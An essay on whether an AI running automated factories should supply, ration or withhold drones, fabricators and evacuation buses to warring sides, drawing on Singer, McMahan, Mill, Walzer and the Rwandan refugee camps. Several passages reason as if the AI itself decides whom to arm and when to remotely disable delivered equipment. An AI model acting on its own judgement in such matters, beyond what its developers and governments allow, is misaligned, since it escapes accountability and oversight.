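# Whether a powerful AI should supply or withhold advanced technology in a war

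## What is decided when one side of a war asks an AI for technology?

The sides in a war rarely make everything they fight with. They get rifles, aircraft, fuel and spare parts from outsiders, and in recent wars also drones, software and satellite links. A supplier is whoever controls such a technology and can give, limit or refuse it. So far, suppliers have been states and companies. An artificial intelligence (AI) able to plan, answer requests and run machinery could become one if it came to control advanced production. It would then have to respond when people at war asked for its help.

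Supplying means handing over a technology or keeping a service running. In April 2022, two months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States announced that it would send Ukraine 121 Phoenix Ghosts, small drones that detonate on impact. Withholding means refusing to provide a technology or ceasing to provide it. *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia* (Gordon 2022) mentions the US shipment and reports that DJI, whose consumer drones both armies were flying, stopped selling to either country.

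Rationing lies between supplying and withholding. The supplier provides a limited amount, allows only some uses, or sets limits that it can change later. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic rationed Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. That ability makes the model dual-use, meaning useful for both civilian and military purposes. Under *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave the model to eleven named partners and some 40 other organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers found them.

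Intervention is outside action meant to change the course of another society's conflict, and it includes sending arms as well as troops. Sending Phoenix Ghost drones to Ukraine was an intervention on Ukraine's side. Non-intervention is the principle that outsiders should leave a society to settle its own political conflicts. A neighbouring state that follows it in a civil war arms neither the government nor the rebels. Withholding is easy to confuse with non-intervention, but a supplier that has kept one army's drones flying for a year changes the war by stopping.

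### A government, an armed movement and three requests

Suppose that an AI runs a network of automated factories. Side A is a government that other states recognise. Side B, an armed movement with a foreign backer, has attacked it. A is no innocent, though: it rules B's home region harshly. A asks the AI for three things:

- fabricators, machines that can make many kinds of goods, from hand tools to munitions;
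- 200 drones, some for air defence and some for strikes;
- transport for 300,000 civilians whom the fighting has trapped, in vehicles that could also carry troops.

B then asks for the same.

A's recognition and B's attack both count in A's favour, but A's rule over B's region counts against it. B's foreign backer complicates staying out, because it will keep helping B whether or not the AI gives A anything.

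### Fabricators, drones and transport

The goods on A's list differ in how easily a warring side can use them to fight, whether the supplier can take them back, and whether they multiply.

The drones are already weapons when they arrive. There is only limited reason to treat the air-defence part of the order as harmless, because what a drone is used for depends a good deal on what its owner fits to it. Tollast (2025), in *Drones*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, notes that interceptor drones often use the same motors as ordinary multirotor drones, the hovering kind with several propellers. He also describes how Ukrainian units built night bombers that closely followed the design of farm drones.

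How much 200 drones matter depends on the drone and on the war. Ukraine aimed to procure 4.5 million small camera-guided attack drones in 2025, according to a figure that Tollast treats as a rough indicator. At that rate, it would acquire 200 in about 23 minutes. The comparison is less lopsided for larger, long-range drones. DroneXL's *China vs. Ukraine* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times investigation, puts Russian output of Geran and Garpiya attack drones above 5,000 a month by November 2025, so 200 is a little over one day's production. In a smaller war, the same number might matter far more. The supply would also run out, since most small attack drones fly only once. Tollast cites a typical success rate of 30 per cent for their sorties, with much worse results from badly trained pilots. At the typical rate, 200 of them would score about sixty hits, and A would then ask for more.

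Transport is the most harmless item on the list and the quickest to convert to military use. With fifty seats each, 300 buses can move 300,000 people in twenty trips. The same buses can carry 15,000 soldiers at once without modification.

A Norwegian operator has examined whether a supplier could stop such a bus after handing it over. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes how the company, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two buses inside a mountain, cut off from outside signals. Yutong, the maker of the new Chinese bus, had access to the controls for battery and power supply over the mobile network, and could therefore in theory stop the bus. The three-year-old Dutch bus had no such link. electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025) reports the company's statement that no one can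 manipulate steering, braking or acceleration through its software, which does not fully answer Ruter's point about the power supply. More important for A and B, the Chinese bus had a single channel to the outside, and Ruter found it easy to isolate. An army that feared a remote stop would presumably do the same immediately.

Fabricators are harder to judge than the other two because their use in the war depends on designs the recipient loads later. A partial version already exists. In 2026 the American firm Firestorm Labs took industrial 3D printers, packed in two shipping containers, aboard a US Navy ship for two weeks. *A Drone Factory at Sea* (Magill, 2026), relying on the firm's own account, reports that the printers made more than 1,000 components, including the printed parts of 12 small drones, a part for an Apache attack helicopter and an adapter for inflatable life preservers. The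 firm has sold the same equipment to California's fire service.

At that pace, one installation would take about eight months to match A's order of 200 drones, and it could then keep making more. The voyage was meant only as a small build, so the true capacity may be higher. But the account doesn't describe the printers making motors or flight electronics, and Tollast finds that the bottlenecks in drone production are motors, sensors and electronics. A fabricator that can't make those parts would be much less useful than A expects.

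A fabricator, unlike a drone or a bus, might make more of itself. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a plant near Mount Fuji where robots made by the Japanese manufacturer FANUC have assembled other FANUC robots around the clock since 2001. But assembly is only the last step in making a robot, and AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* cautions that machines making more machines need not mean hordes of robots building robots, because the industry behind any one product is so complicated.

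How fast the fabricators can copy themselves matters a great deal here. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that the physical output of a fully automated economy would double roughly every year. At that rate, ten fabricators would become eighty in three years, and many wars end sooner than that. If each could copy itself in a month, ten would become some 40,000 in one year. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself that fast, and the estimate for a whole economy is a loose guide to the growth of a few machines in a war zone.

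Copying also makes the technology harder to recall. A remote lock can disable a fabricator but not the shells it has already made, and it can disable copies of the fabricator only if they have the lock too.

### Five possible answers

The AI can answer A and B in five ways, and it can answer differently for each good.

1. **Supply one side.** The AI equips A, or B, and accepts that it is trying to change the outcome.
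2. **Supply both.** Each side gets the same list. Equal deliveries need not have equal effects: an armed movement with no industry gains more from a fabricator than a government that already has arms factories. Nor do deliveries to both sides stay equal by themselves. Chinese firms supply drone parts to both Russia and Ukraine, and Tollast finds the flow to Russia growing while controls on exports to Ukraine tighten.
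3. **Ration.** The AI might send buses that run only on agreed evacuation routes, drones that can attack only aircraft, or fabricators with a lock against munitions.
4. **Refuse both.** Neither side gets anything.
5. **Refer the decision.** The AI passes the request to its developer, a government or an international body. While that body deliberates, A and B receive nothing, so for the 300,000 civilians a slow referral is the same as a refusal.

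DJI's suspension in 2022 is the clearest real case of refusing both sides. The company's notice cites a review of "compliance requirements in various jurisdictions" (DJI, 2022), but its spokesman told Gordon that DJI was acting on principle and wanted to help ensure that nobody used its drones in combat. Both armies went on using them. By that summer, according to Tollast, each was regularly reprogramming DJI drones to get round factory settings such as altitude limits. DroneXL quotes an investor in Ukrainian defence companies as saying that Chinese export controls more generally have caused a little friction but no interruption, because buyers on both sides use intermediaries in third countries.

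If the refusal had held in the spring of 2022, it would have hurt Ukraine more than Russia. Tollast cites a Ukrainian charity's account that Ukraine's forces had used thousands of DJI's Mavic drones to defend Kyiv, while Russia had few reconnaissance drones and kept them mostly for other work.

### What separates an AI from a state or an arms dealer

States and arms dealers have answered requests like A's for centuries, and much of what people have learned from that experience should also apply to an AI. An AI like the one in the worked case would differ from states and arms dealers in four ways, some of which already partly exist.

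**Near-monopoly.** If an arms dealer turns A down, A usually goes to another dealer. If the AI controls nearly all advanced production, its refusal may settle whether A gets the goods at all, and it can't excuse a sale by saying that someone else would have made it. The closest present case is China, which Tollast reports supplies about 80 per cent of the world market for multirotor drones and their components. This gives China leverage, and in December 2024 it withheld batteries from the American drone maker Skydio. But China has many competing firms, whose goods reach restricted buyers through third countries, while a single AI with comparable control over production is hypothetical.

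**Low cost of supply.** A state that gives away missiles depletes its own stocks, which is often a respectable reason to refuse. Small drones are already cheap. Tollast reports prices of several hundred dollars for some models in Ukraine, and a US Army budget request that works out at about $5,800 per drone, including its share of the controls. At those prices, 200 small drones would cost roughly $100,000 to $1.2 million.

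A further assumption is that fabricators and hundreds of vehicles cost the supplier almost nothing. Some factories already run almost without people. People's Daily Online's *「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて AIが支える中国の24時間連続スマート製造* (2026), a Chinese state outlet's report, describes a plant at ten in the evening with hardly anyone in sight, where driverless carts carry parts to more than ten large machine tools. A whole car plant without workers is still a forecast. Infobae's *Crearían la primera fábrica de vehículos y sin humanos para 2030* (2026) predicts one before 2030.

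**Remote control after delivery.** A supplier of connected machines may be able to control them for as long as they run, whereas an arms dealer has little say over rifles he has already shipped. In 2022, DJI offered to ground all its drones in Ukraine by geofencing, a software limit on where a drone will fly, and the provider of satellite internet in Ukraine could cut off service that its customers already relied on. Such control is incomplete, since recipients cut links and rewrite software. Where it works, the supplier decides every day whether to keep supplying. An AI with this control could not disclaim responsibility for a massacre in the second year of the war on the grounds that it had handed over the drones in the first.

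**It is unclear who would be accountable.** A government that arms a belligerent answers to voters, courts and other states. An arms dealer needs an export licence and can go to prison. If an AI arms A and A's troops use the drones on a village, the developer could blame the owner of the factories, the owner could blame the AI's judgement, and the AI holds no office from which it could be removed. Nobody has had to settle such a case, because no AI has yet been the supplier. Present disputes over access are between people and institutions. According to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, the US government told Anthropic in June 2026 to limit its Mythos model to US citizens, and the company withdrew it from everyone.

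### An AI that decides, and an AI that carries out a decision

The request to "an AI" can therefore mean two different things. In one version of the worked case, a company or a government decides that A gets the transport and B does not. The AI schedules production, sends the vehicles and enforces the limits on their use. It may do this faster than any ministry, but the supplier is still the company or government, and it raises the same questions that people already ask about arms exporters. Every real example above is of this kind. Anthropic's managers chose who would get Mythos Preview, and DJI's chose to stop selling.

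In the other version, the AI itself weighs A's claims against B's and chooses. This also raises the questions of whether it should hold such power at all and, if it thinks it should not, what it should do with a request.

Many cases fall between these two. Suppose that A's government and the AI's developer agree that vehicles are for civilians only. The AI still has to judge whether the men of fighting age in a particular convoy are refugees or soldiers out of uniform, and it may have to do so thousands of times a day with nobody checking. The AI would then in practice decide who leaves the city, even though people wrote the rule.

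## Does refusing aid to people who ask for it wrong them?

The fighting trapped the 300,000 civilians before A asked for buses, so the AI does not trap anyone by turning down all three of A's requests. Yet the AI could get them out without giving up much, and a well-known argument in moral philosophy implies that leaving them there would be wrong.

### When helping costs almost nothing

By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into destitute refugees. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries were acting wrongly by not paying to keep them alive. He reasoned as follows:

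1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving up things that matter far less, such as clothes they buy only to look well dressed.
4. So they ought to give, and it is wrong not to.

Singer takes the first premise for granted. He supports the second by imagining that he walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, even though he will muddy his clothes. He argues that it makes no moral difference whether the child is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, or whether other people are standing around the pond doing nothing. He also offers a weaker version of the second premise: we must prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything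 morally significant.

Much of the resistance to this argument is about how much people would have to give up. Singer thought that on the strong version we should keep giving until giving more would hurt us as much as it helped the refugees. He reports the worry that a moral code so far beyond what ordinary people can manage would break down, and the philosopher John Arthur's view that we may give our own interests extra weight because they are ours. An AI that runs automated factories could hardly make either objection. It has no family to support, and it would give up some factory time and, for the drones, goods worth perhaps a million dollars. Even the weaker premise, which Singer later said excuses people too easily, would apply to it.

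If the AI controlled nearly all advanced production, it also couldn't point to other possible helpers. This matters to people who think Singer's duty is too broad. *Reason for Rescue*, an essay on beneficence, defends a narrower duty based on "unique dependence", which roughly means that nobody else is in a position to help. A's civilians may come close to depending on the AI in this way, though less so if a neighbouring country could evacuate them in ordinary buses.

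But Singer says that "without sacrificing" also means without causing anything comparably bad or doing something wrong in itself. If a strike drone kills a family in B's region, their deaths count against supplying it, even though the AI has given up almost nothing. His argument therefore applies almost fully to the buses. It applies to the drones only if they prevent much more harm than they cause, and it can't settle by itself whether A may have weapons.

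Singer also notes that by "obligation" he means only what one ought to do. That leaves open whether a refusal wrongs the civilians themselves. To wrong someone is to violate a claim they hold, as when you break a promise to a friend. Thomas Aquinas, whom Singer quotes, believed that the poor do hold such a claim, because the rich owe them any surplus by natural right. Many later philosophers think that people's claims to be helped are much weaker than their claims not to be harmed.

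### Does a refusal only allow harm?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out Philippa Foot's version of this view. Foot looks at the sequence of events that leads to a harm and asks how the agent is related to it. The agent can

- initiate the sequence, by setting it going;
- sustain it, by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped;
- enable it, by removing a barrier that would have stopped it;
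- forbear to prevent it, by not stepping in.

Foot counts initiating or sustaining a harmful sequence of events as doing harm, and enabling one or forbearing to prevent it as allowing harm. Doing harm infringes a negative right, which is a right against interference, while allowing harm infringes at most a positive right, which is a right to aid. Infringing a positive right is usually easier to justify.

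An AI that never sends A any buses refrains from preventing whatever happens to the civilians. The same is true if bombs kill people whom the air-defence drones would have saved, had the AI sent them. But if its factories were already making B's shells, the AI would be sustaining the attack on the city and could no longer say it had merely stayed out of the war.

To explain why allowing harm should be easier to justify than doing it, Frances Kamm points to two features of letting someone die. The victim loses only life that he would have had through the agent's help, and saving him would mean interfering with the agent. Fiona Woollard similarly argues that our bodies and belongings would not really be ours if we were always morally required to use them for other people's needs. The first of Kamm's features is present when the AI refuses to help A's civilians. The second is doubtful, since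 it is hard to say what an AI loses when it uses its factory time to meet someone else's need.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm argues that prohibitions on harming that are based on the victim's moral status apply to machines such as self-driving cars as much as to people. She also argues that a rationale based on the agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine without experiences. If the same is true of the freedom to refuse aid, an AI is as strictly bound as anyone not to do harm and has less excuse than a person for not helping. This is plausible only for an AI that decides for itself, because when an AI carries out a company's decision, the freedom and property at stake are the company's.

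Some philosophers reject the distinction between killing and letting die. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels argues that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. In his best-known example, Smith drowns a boy in the bath. In a second version, Jones comes to drown the boy but finds him already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Most people see no moral difference between the two men. Warren Quinn replied that killing can be harder to justify than letting die, even if unjustified killing is exactly as bad as letting someone die without justification. Quinn's reply seems right, and it still allows a refusal to be judged by its motives. An AI that refused to provide the buses because it wanted A's people to die would be in Jones's position, and could not defend itself on the grounds that it had only allowed their deaths.

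### Never giving, stopping and disabling

The AI may still control its goods after delivery, so it can refuse aid at several points. Foot's categories are too coarse to separate these refusals. She would put grounding a drone in use in the same category as never sending it, because grounding it removes a barrier to harm.

McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, distinguishes cases by who provided the aid, whether it now sustains itself or still needs something from the provider, and whether it has begun to work. Ending aid counts as letting die only if the person who ends it also provided it, and it either still needs more from him or is not yet working. In one of his cases, a man learns that his accountant is about to give away a tenth of his income by mistake, and phones to stop the gift. The villagers whom the money would have saved die, and he has let them die.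 In another, a firefighter puts a free-standing net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy kills him by pulling it away.

Applied to A's order, this gives three kinds of refusal.

If the AI never supplies the drones or fabricators, it has no aid to withdraw and has at most let people die. McMahan would presumably say the same if the AI turned a shipment back at the border, since the drones in it would not yet be protecting anyone.

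The AI might stop aid that it has to keep providing. For example, the air-defence drones might rely on the AI's data centres to recognise targets, or the fabricators might need a weekly delivery of motors. The AI uses its own resources every week to provide this support. If it stops, it allows the people the drones were protecting to die.

The AI might instead disable something that A already has and can run alone, such as a fabricator that uses A's own electricity, metal and staff. If the AI remotely locks that machine while it is making parts for a city's water pumps, and people die from bad water, then on McMahan's tests the AI has done harm, even though it built the machine.

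Doing harm may still be justified. If A's troops turn the drones on a village, the troops have no right to keep flying them, and the AI has a special reason to ground them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle in which a woman poisoned a teapot in the morning and can still warn the man who will drink from it. Jason Hanna judges that she must warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead, because otherwise her earlier act will become a killing. The AI is in a somewhat similar position. The likeness is imperfect, since A's soldiers make their own choice to attack the village, but the AI is no longer a bystander because it delivered the drones.

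A supplier could exploit the distinction between stopping aid and disabling equipment by building fabricators that run only if it sends a new digital key each month, then describing every shutdown as a decision not to renew. McMahan treats some disconnections as letting die because the equipment keeps drawing on the provider's resources. Sending a key uses almost none of the supplier's resources, and the key exists only so that the supplier can stop the machine, so withholding it is much closer to disabling. Elon Musk relied on a similar distinction when he claimed that his company had "not activated" its Starlink satellite service near Crimea, as opposed to switching it off.

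*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), written by philosophers at Gothenburg and Oxford, raises a deeper objection to McMahan's test. He counts aid as continuing if it uses resources that "properly belong" to the provider. Whether something properly belongs to you is already a moral question, so the test assumes part of what it should explain. The paper classes every withdrawal of working aid as causing death, but adds that forbidding a supplier to withdraw aid it was free not to give would be absurd.

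Ownership is an especially awkward question for an AI. A company that owns its factories may be entitled to withdraw their output. But if an AI has simply come to run most of the world's production, it is not at all clear that it owns any of the output, and A might have as good a claim to it as anyone.

McMahan himself doubted how much these distinctions matter. At the end of his 1993 paper, he found it hard to believe that how an agent brings about an outcome could be more important than the outcome itself (the passage is reproduced in Stafforini's *doing and allowing*). It seems best to treat the three kinds of refusal as needing different amounts of justification, with the least for never giving and the most for disabling. A supplier that expects to have doubts about providing the fabricators should therefore consider them before delivery, when refusing needs the least justification.

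### What a request adds

The drowning child in Peter Singer's pond example doesn't have to ask for help, so the duty to rescue can't come from a request. But a request does remove one objection to helping, which is that the helper is imposing on people who would rather be left alone.

Consent removes the objection to putting people at risk only for those who have actually agreed. Quinn argued that a person's body is his own only if his say over it can override other people's greater needs. A woman who boards a bus knowing that the road is under fire has accepted the danger herself, but A's government can't accept danger for villagers in B's region who may be under its strike drones. So a request for transport, unlike one for strike drones, can come with the consent of most of the people it puts at risk.

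Even the request for buses comes from A, not from the people who need them. As a recognized government, A has some standing to ask on behalf of its citizens. But some of the 300,000 may come from the region that A rules harshly, and A may want them moved for reasons they would not share. The AI should treat A's request as evidence that people are trapped and, where it can, ask those people whether they want to leave.

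There is a stronger case that refusal wrongs people when the AI has already promised to help. If the AI tells A that buses will arrive in ten days, families may stay in the city while the last road out is still open. If it then refuses to send the buses, it has broken its word and left those families worse off than if it had refused immediately. They can fairly say that it wronged them. This is also a reason to avoid vague encouragement while a request is under review. A promise of drones is less binding, because A could not hold the AI to it after using the first delivery to attack civilians.

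A supplier can also create the need that it later declines to meet. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* describes a drug that may prolong a dying patient's life, but his body adapts to it so thoroughly that he dies of shock when the drug is stopped. Whoever stops the drug has introduced a new cause of death. A year of air defence from the AI could leave A in a similar position. If A closed its own drone workshops and stopped training gunners because the AI's drones were better, a sudden halt would expose its cities to attacks it could once have countered by itself.

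A near-monopolist might make people dependent on it without ever dealing with them, by driving every other manufacturer out of business. Whether or not it has dealt with them, it owes them at least enough notice to find a replacement. If there is none, it can't claim the same freedom to refuse as a supplier that never got involved.

### The Rwandan camps

The main reason to refuse aid to people in danger is that it can prolong the war that endangered them. Fiona Terry, who coordinated work in Tanzania in late 1994 for the French section of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), considers this the central paradox of relief. In *Condemned to Repeat*, she argues that agencies often behave as though the decision to give aid settles the ethical question, and ignore how the aid then affects the conflict. The camps that followed the Rwandan genocide are one of her four cases.

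According to MSF's own study, *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (Binet, 2026), extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the killing of between 800,000 and one million people between April and July 1994, nearly all from the Tutsi minority. A Tutsi-led rebel army then took power. The defeated officials and soldiers fled to Zaire (today the Democratic Republic of Congo), Tanzania and Burundi, and took hundreds of thousands of people with them. Some went because they were threatened, others because they believed official propaganda or feared reprisals.

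Cholera broke out in Zaire in July, and MSF and other agencies rushed in to treat it. When the epidemic was under control, they found that the organisers of the genocide were running the camps. The organisers diverted aid on a large scale, threatened refugees who wanted to go home, and used the camps as bases from which to retake Rwanda.

The clearest example of how they gained such control is Benaco, a camp in Tanzania that filled up in the spring. The agencies laid it out according to Rwanda's administrative divisions, which left the former mayors in charge. According to Binet, the leaders drew up the lists of food recipients, exaggerated the numbers, and kept much of the food for themselves. In June they claimed a population of 340,000, and the UN refugee agency used that figure. It also paid some of the mayors $24 a month as assistants.

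At first this looked like good organisation. An MSF administrator recalled that food distribution took place without a fight and that a measles campaign reached 90 per cent of its target within weeks. He had shaken hands with a mayor who was a notorious killer, without grasping who these people were.

By November, it was public knowledge who controlled the camps. "The militias and the military totally control the camps," an MSF spokeswoman said in The Moscow Times' *Rwanda Gangs Take Over, Aid Groups Retreat*. Fifteen other agencies, including Oxfam and CARE, threatened to stop work unless someone provided security. The agencies in Zaire asked the UN Security Council for an international police force to separate the refugees from the killers, but they did not get one.

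MSF's sections then split over whether to stay. The French section left Zaire in November and Tanzania in December, when the medical emergency was over, because it refused to strengthen the perpetrators or make them look legitimate. The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed because the refugees still needed help and the sections thought more could be done to break the leaders' hold. The Belgians tried to loosen the leaders' grip on the aid, and the Dutch documented abuses to press governments to act. Binet records that in July 1995 the Belgian and Dutch sections concluded that nothing had improved and decided to leave too.

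The French left, but this did not free the refugees either, so events did not clearly prove them right. The Moscow Times counted 85 aid groups there, so one group could leave without cutting off the leaders' supplies. If a group providing nearly all the aid had left, it would have cut off the refugees' food as well as the leaders' supplies. Such a group could instead have insisted on distributing food without going through the leaders, which dozens of separate agencies would have struggled to do together, but it could not have supplied the missing police force.

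The agencies that stayed may have been complicit, meaning responsible for contributing to a wrong that someone else committed. Lepora and Goodin's *Grading complicity in Rwandan refugee camps* distinguishes cooperation, collaboration and collusion with wrongdoers from connivance (roughly, looking the other way) and condoning (treating the wrong as excusable). Their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) treats complicity as a matter of degree. They argue that showing that someone was complicit doesn't settle how much blame they deserve, and that complicity can even be the right choice on balance. They take this view of Oskar Schindler, who kept many people alive by working with the Nazis.

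This is more useful than a verdict of guilty or not guilty. The agencies never shared the leaders' aims, and the refugees needed the food. But the agencies' contribution was large, and the leaders openly intended to finish the genocide. Giving a mayor a sack of grain in May was a mistake. By November, the agencies knew they were feeding a man who was preparing for another war, and only the hunger of the refugees in his charge could justify it. Singer's principle also allows for this, since he accepted in a later postscript that there is no duty to give aid that is unlikely to work.

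### Buses for 300,000 people

The civilian transport is the hardest of A's requests to refuse. People may die without it, the AI would give up almost nothing by providing it, and there may be no other supplier. Not all of these reasons apply as strongly to the drones or the fabricators. The drones kill people who never agreed to the risk. The fabricators could meet civilian needs, but so could finished pumps and medicines, which the AI can send without also sending the means to make shells.

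The buses could help sustain the war to some extent, as the food in the camps did. The same 300 vehicles can move 15,000 soldiers, and a garrison with fewer civilians to feed can hold out longer. But the evacuation takes only ten days if each bus makes two trips a day, whereas the Rwandan leaders lived off relief for more than a year. And an AI that withheld the buses to shorten the siege would be using the civilians to put pressure on A, much as the killers in the camps used refugees as human shields.

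Much of the remaining risk comes from handing over the buses. The AI can instead keep them and offer rides, which still meets the civilians' need. If soldiers start boarding, the AI can stop its own service without disabling A's property. A's government has no claim to the buses, even if it asked for them, as long as its people can get out.

Suppose, though, that A will admit only buses under its own control. The AI would then contribute to whatever A did with them afterwards. It should probably still supply them, because so many lives are at stake and ordinary buses add only modestly to an army's strength. That would change if A had no other transport and was about to use them to attack civilians.

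The AI should refuse to provide even rides in two situations. The first is when A is expelling people who want to stay, because the AI would itself wrong them by busing them out. The second is when the rides lead to a place where armed men will control the passengers' food and movements, as in Zaire. In that case, the AI should look for another destination before refusing, because the passengers would still be in danger where they were.

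B has also asked for transport. A duty based on need has to be impartial, which means giving aid by need alone, regardless of side. B's attack on A may be a good reason to deny drones to B's fighters, but the civilians trapped behind B's lines did not order the attack, and they have the same claim to a seat as A's civilians.

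## Should a people be left to win its own war?

The 300,000 civilians need buses regardless of which side should win. The drones and fabricators, however, could determine who wins, and a long tradition in political philosophy holds that outsiders should leave the outcome of a war to the people who will live with it. An AI that accepted this view might refuse to give A drones even if it thought A was in the right.

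### Mill on freedom won by outsiders

Mill, in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), asked whether a free country may help another people that is fighting its own rulers for liberty. As a general rule, he thought it may not. He reasoned as follows:

1. Free institutions last only where people are determined to keep them. Otherwise some minister or general soon abolishes them or empties them of meaning.
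2. The only good evidence of that determination is that enough people to win the contest will "brave labour and danger" for it.
3. The struggle also strengthens their determination, because people become attached to what they have long made sacrifices for.
4. A people freed by outsiders has neither given this evidence nor had this training, so it will probably lose its freedom again.

The struggle therefore both tests a people and teaches them. Mill concluded that a free country should seldom give rebels more than "the moral support of its opinion", though he did not rule out doing more. He objected more strongly to helping governments, because he thought a government that needs foreign support to make its own citizens obey ought not to exist.

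History only loosely supports Mill's argument. The American colonists won their independence with the help of a French army and fleet, and West Germany and Japan became lasting democracies after Allied armies occupied them. Mill could answer that the colonists had already been fighting for years. He also said a nation that wins a defensive war may refuse to make peace with a ruler who would still threaten it. This would justify the Allies in removing the old rulers, but it doesn't explain why the freedom lasted. Mill therefore seems to have found a tendency that has exceptions.

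Mill made three exceptions. The first is self-defence, which doesn't apply to an AI that nobody is attacking. The second is a civil war so evenly balanced that it drags on, or one in which the winner could hold down the loser only by great cruelty. In such a war, neighbouring states may demand that both sides stop fighting and accept a fair compromise. Mill's example was England's intervention in Portugal. He admitted that it looked like dishonest support for the government, since it came just as the rebels were starting to win, but he pointed out that within a few years the rebel leaders were ministers of the crown they had fought.

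The third exception matters most for A and B. If a foreign power oppresses a people, or supports the tyrant who does, that people may lose however much they value freedom. In 1849, Hungarian rebels seemed likely to defeat Austria until Russia sent troops to crush them. Mill thought England might have been right to stay out of the original fight, but that once Russia joined in, it would have been honourable for England to declare that it would help Hungary if Russia helped Austria. He called this "intervention to enforce non-intervention". The modern term is counter-intervention, which means helping one side only enough to offset outside help already given to the other.

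Mill meant all of this to apply only between nations he considered civilised. In a passage reprinted as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, he claimed that "barbarians" had no rights as nations, because they could not reciprocate when others followed rules and because conquest might do them good, as he thought it had in Roman Gaul and Spain. Mill had worked for the East India Company, and some critics read him as an advocate of forced assimilation. Tunick, in *Tolerant Imperialism*, partly defends him, arguing that he wanted British rule in India to protect legal rights and toleration. Even on this reading, Mill let one society decide that another was not yet fit to govern itself. An AI has a special reason to reject that idea, because if it planned better than any human government, it could apply Mill's description of barbarians to all of them.

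### Walzer on political communities

The American philosopher Michael Walzer revived Mill's rule in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), but he dropped the exclusion and justified the rule differently. Walzer's main concern is whether a society's institutions are its own, whereas Mill's was whether freedom would last.

In *The Moral Standing of States*, Walzer (1980) defends communal self-determination, a people's right to live under political arrangements they have worked out among themselves, however slowly or badly. Foreigners know too little about another society's loyalties and resentments to judge it, so they should presume that its government and community "fit" each other. A tyrant's subjects need not presume this and may rebel whenever they choose, but foreigners who invade on their behalf take that choice away from them.

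Walzer tests this with an imaginary case. A revolution in Algeria ends in a repressive religious dictatorship with deep roots in local culture. Sweden has a chemical that could be put in the water supply to turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats, with no sense of loss. Walzer prefers Swedish politics, yet he is certain that Sweden should not use the chemical. The example removes bloodshed, cost and the risk of failure, so the only objection left should be that the new regime would not be Algerian. But the chemical also changes people's minds without their consent, which would be wrong even if Sweden did it to one person. Arming a rebel doesn't do that, so the example supports Walzer's rule less than he thinks.

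He allows outsiders to disregard the presumption of fit in three situations:

- **Secession or national liberation.** One nation within a state or empire is in active revolt against it.
- **Counter-intervention.** A foreign power has joined a civil war, so others may support the opposing side, whichever side is better.
- **Massacre or enslavement.** A government is killing or enslaving its own people. In 1980, Walzer added the expulsion of very large numbers.

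Beaumont (2024), in *John Stuart Mill on the Suez Canal and the limits of self-defence*, argues that Walzer was wrong to think Mill made no allowance for atrocities, because Mill's exception for civil wars covers severities "repugnant to humanity".

Walzer's exceptions permit outsiders to help B if the people of B's home region are a separate nation in revolt. If they belong to the same nation as everyone else, this is a civil war in which B already has foreign help, and Walzer permits outsiders to help A. The two sides may be fighting over whether the region's people are a separate nation. Mill would also have wanted to know which side was fighting for freedom, since he defended counter-intervention as a way to help the right side when the wrong side already had help.

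### Does the rule protect peoples or their rulers?

Four critics replied that Walzer had protected states at the expense of the people in them. Richard Wasserstrom asked how an attack aimed narrowly at a tyrant could take away rights that the tyrant had already taken. David Luban proposed that a war is just if it defends people's basic rights to security and subsistence and the harm it does is proportionate. Charles Beitz thought states had become too interdependent to be treated as separate political arenas. Gerald Doppelt pointed out that the outcome of a civil war may reflect only which side has more force. If so, he saw no more reason to call that outcome self-determination than if foreign troops had played a part.

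Walzer answered Wasserstrom that a tyrant's subjects still have one right that an invader can violate, the right to decide whether and when to revolt. Against Beitz, he cited Cuba and Iran, where local revolutions had changed more than any foreign decision short of invasion could. He replied to Doppelt that armies are social institutions, because soldiers come from families, villages and classes and won't fight for long unless the cause has some support there. He concluded that a long insurrection is evidence that people back the rebels, and that long resistance to it is evidence that people back the government.

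The critics were not persuaded. Luban, in *The Romance of the Nation State*, called the unified nation a myth that glosses over class conflict, violence and repression. Three decades later, Beitz (2009), in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited*, still found the meaning of "fit" unclear. Walzer treats it sometimes as something foreigners must presume, sometimes as a standard a government can fail, and sometimes as a fact that may be true even of an illegitimate government.

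The critics seem right about a government like A's, which may fit the capital quite well and B's region not at all. Presuming that it fits the whole country means siding with whoever already holds the territory. But Walzer has a good point about evidence. In most civil wars, he says, people hide, profess loyalty to whoever controls their area, or wait to join the winner. Even an AI that could read every message sent in B's region might not learn whom people there support, because they may be too frightened to say.

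Michael Doyle, a political scientist who has written at length about Mill, keeps the rule against intervention but gives more weight to consequences. In the Carnegie Council interview *Michael Doyle on Nonintervention and the Responsibility to Protect* (2010), he distinguishes two ways to set the rule aside. An outsider disregards it when the reasons for it are absent, as when a government is slaughtering a people who can't determine anything for themselves. An outsider overrides it when those reasons still hold but something else outweighs them, such as enormous casualties in a civil war that nobody can end.

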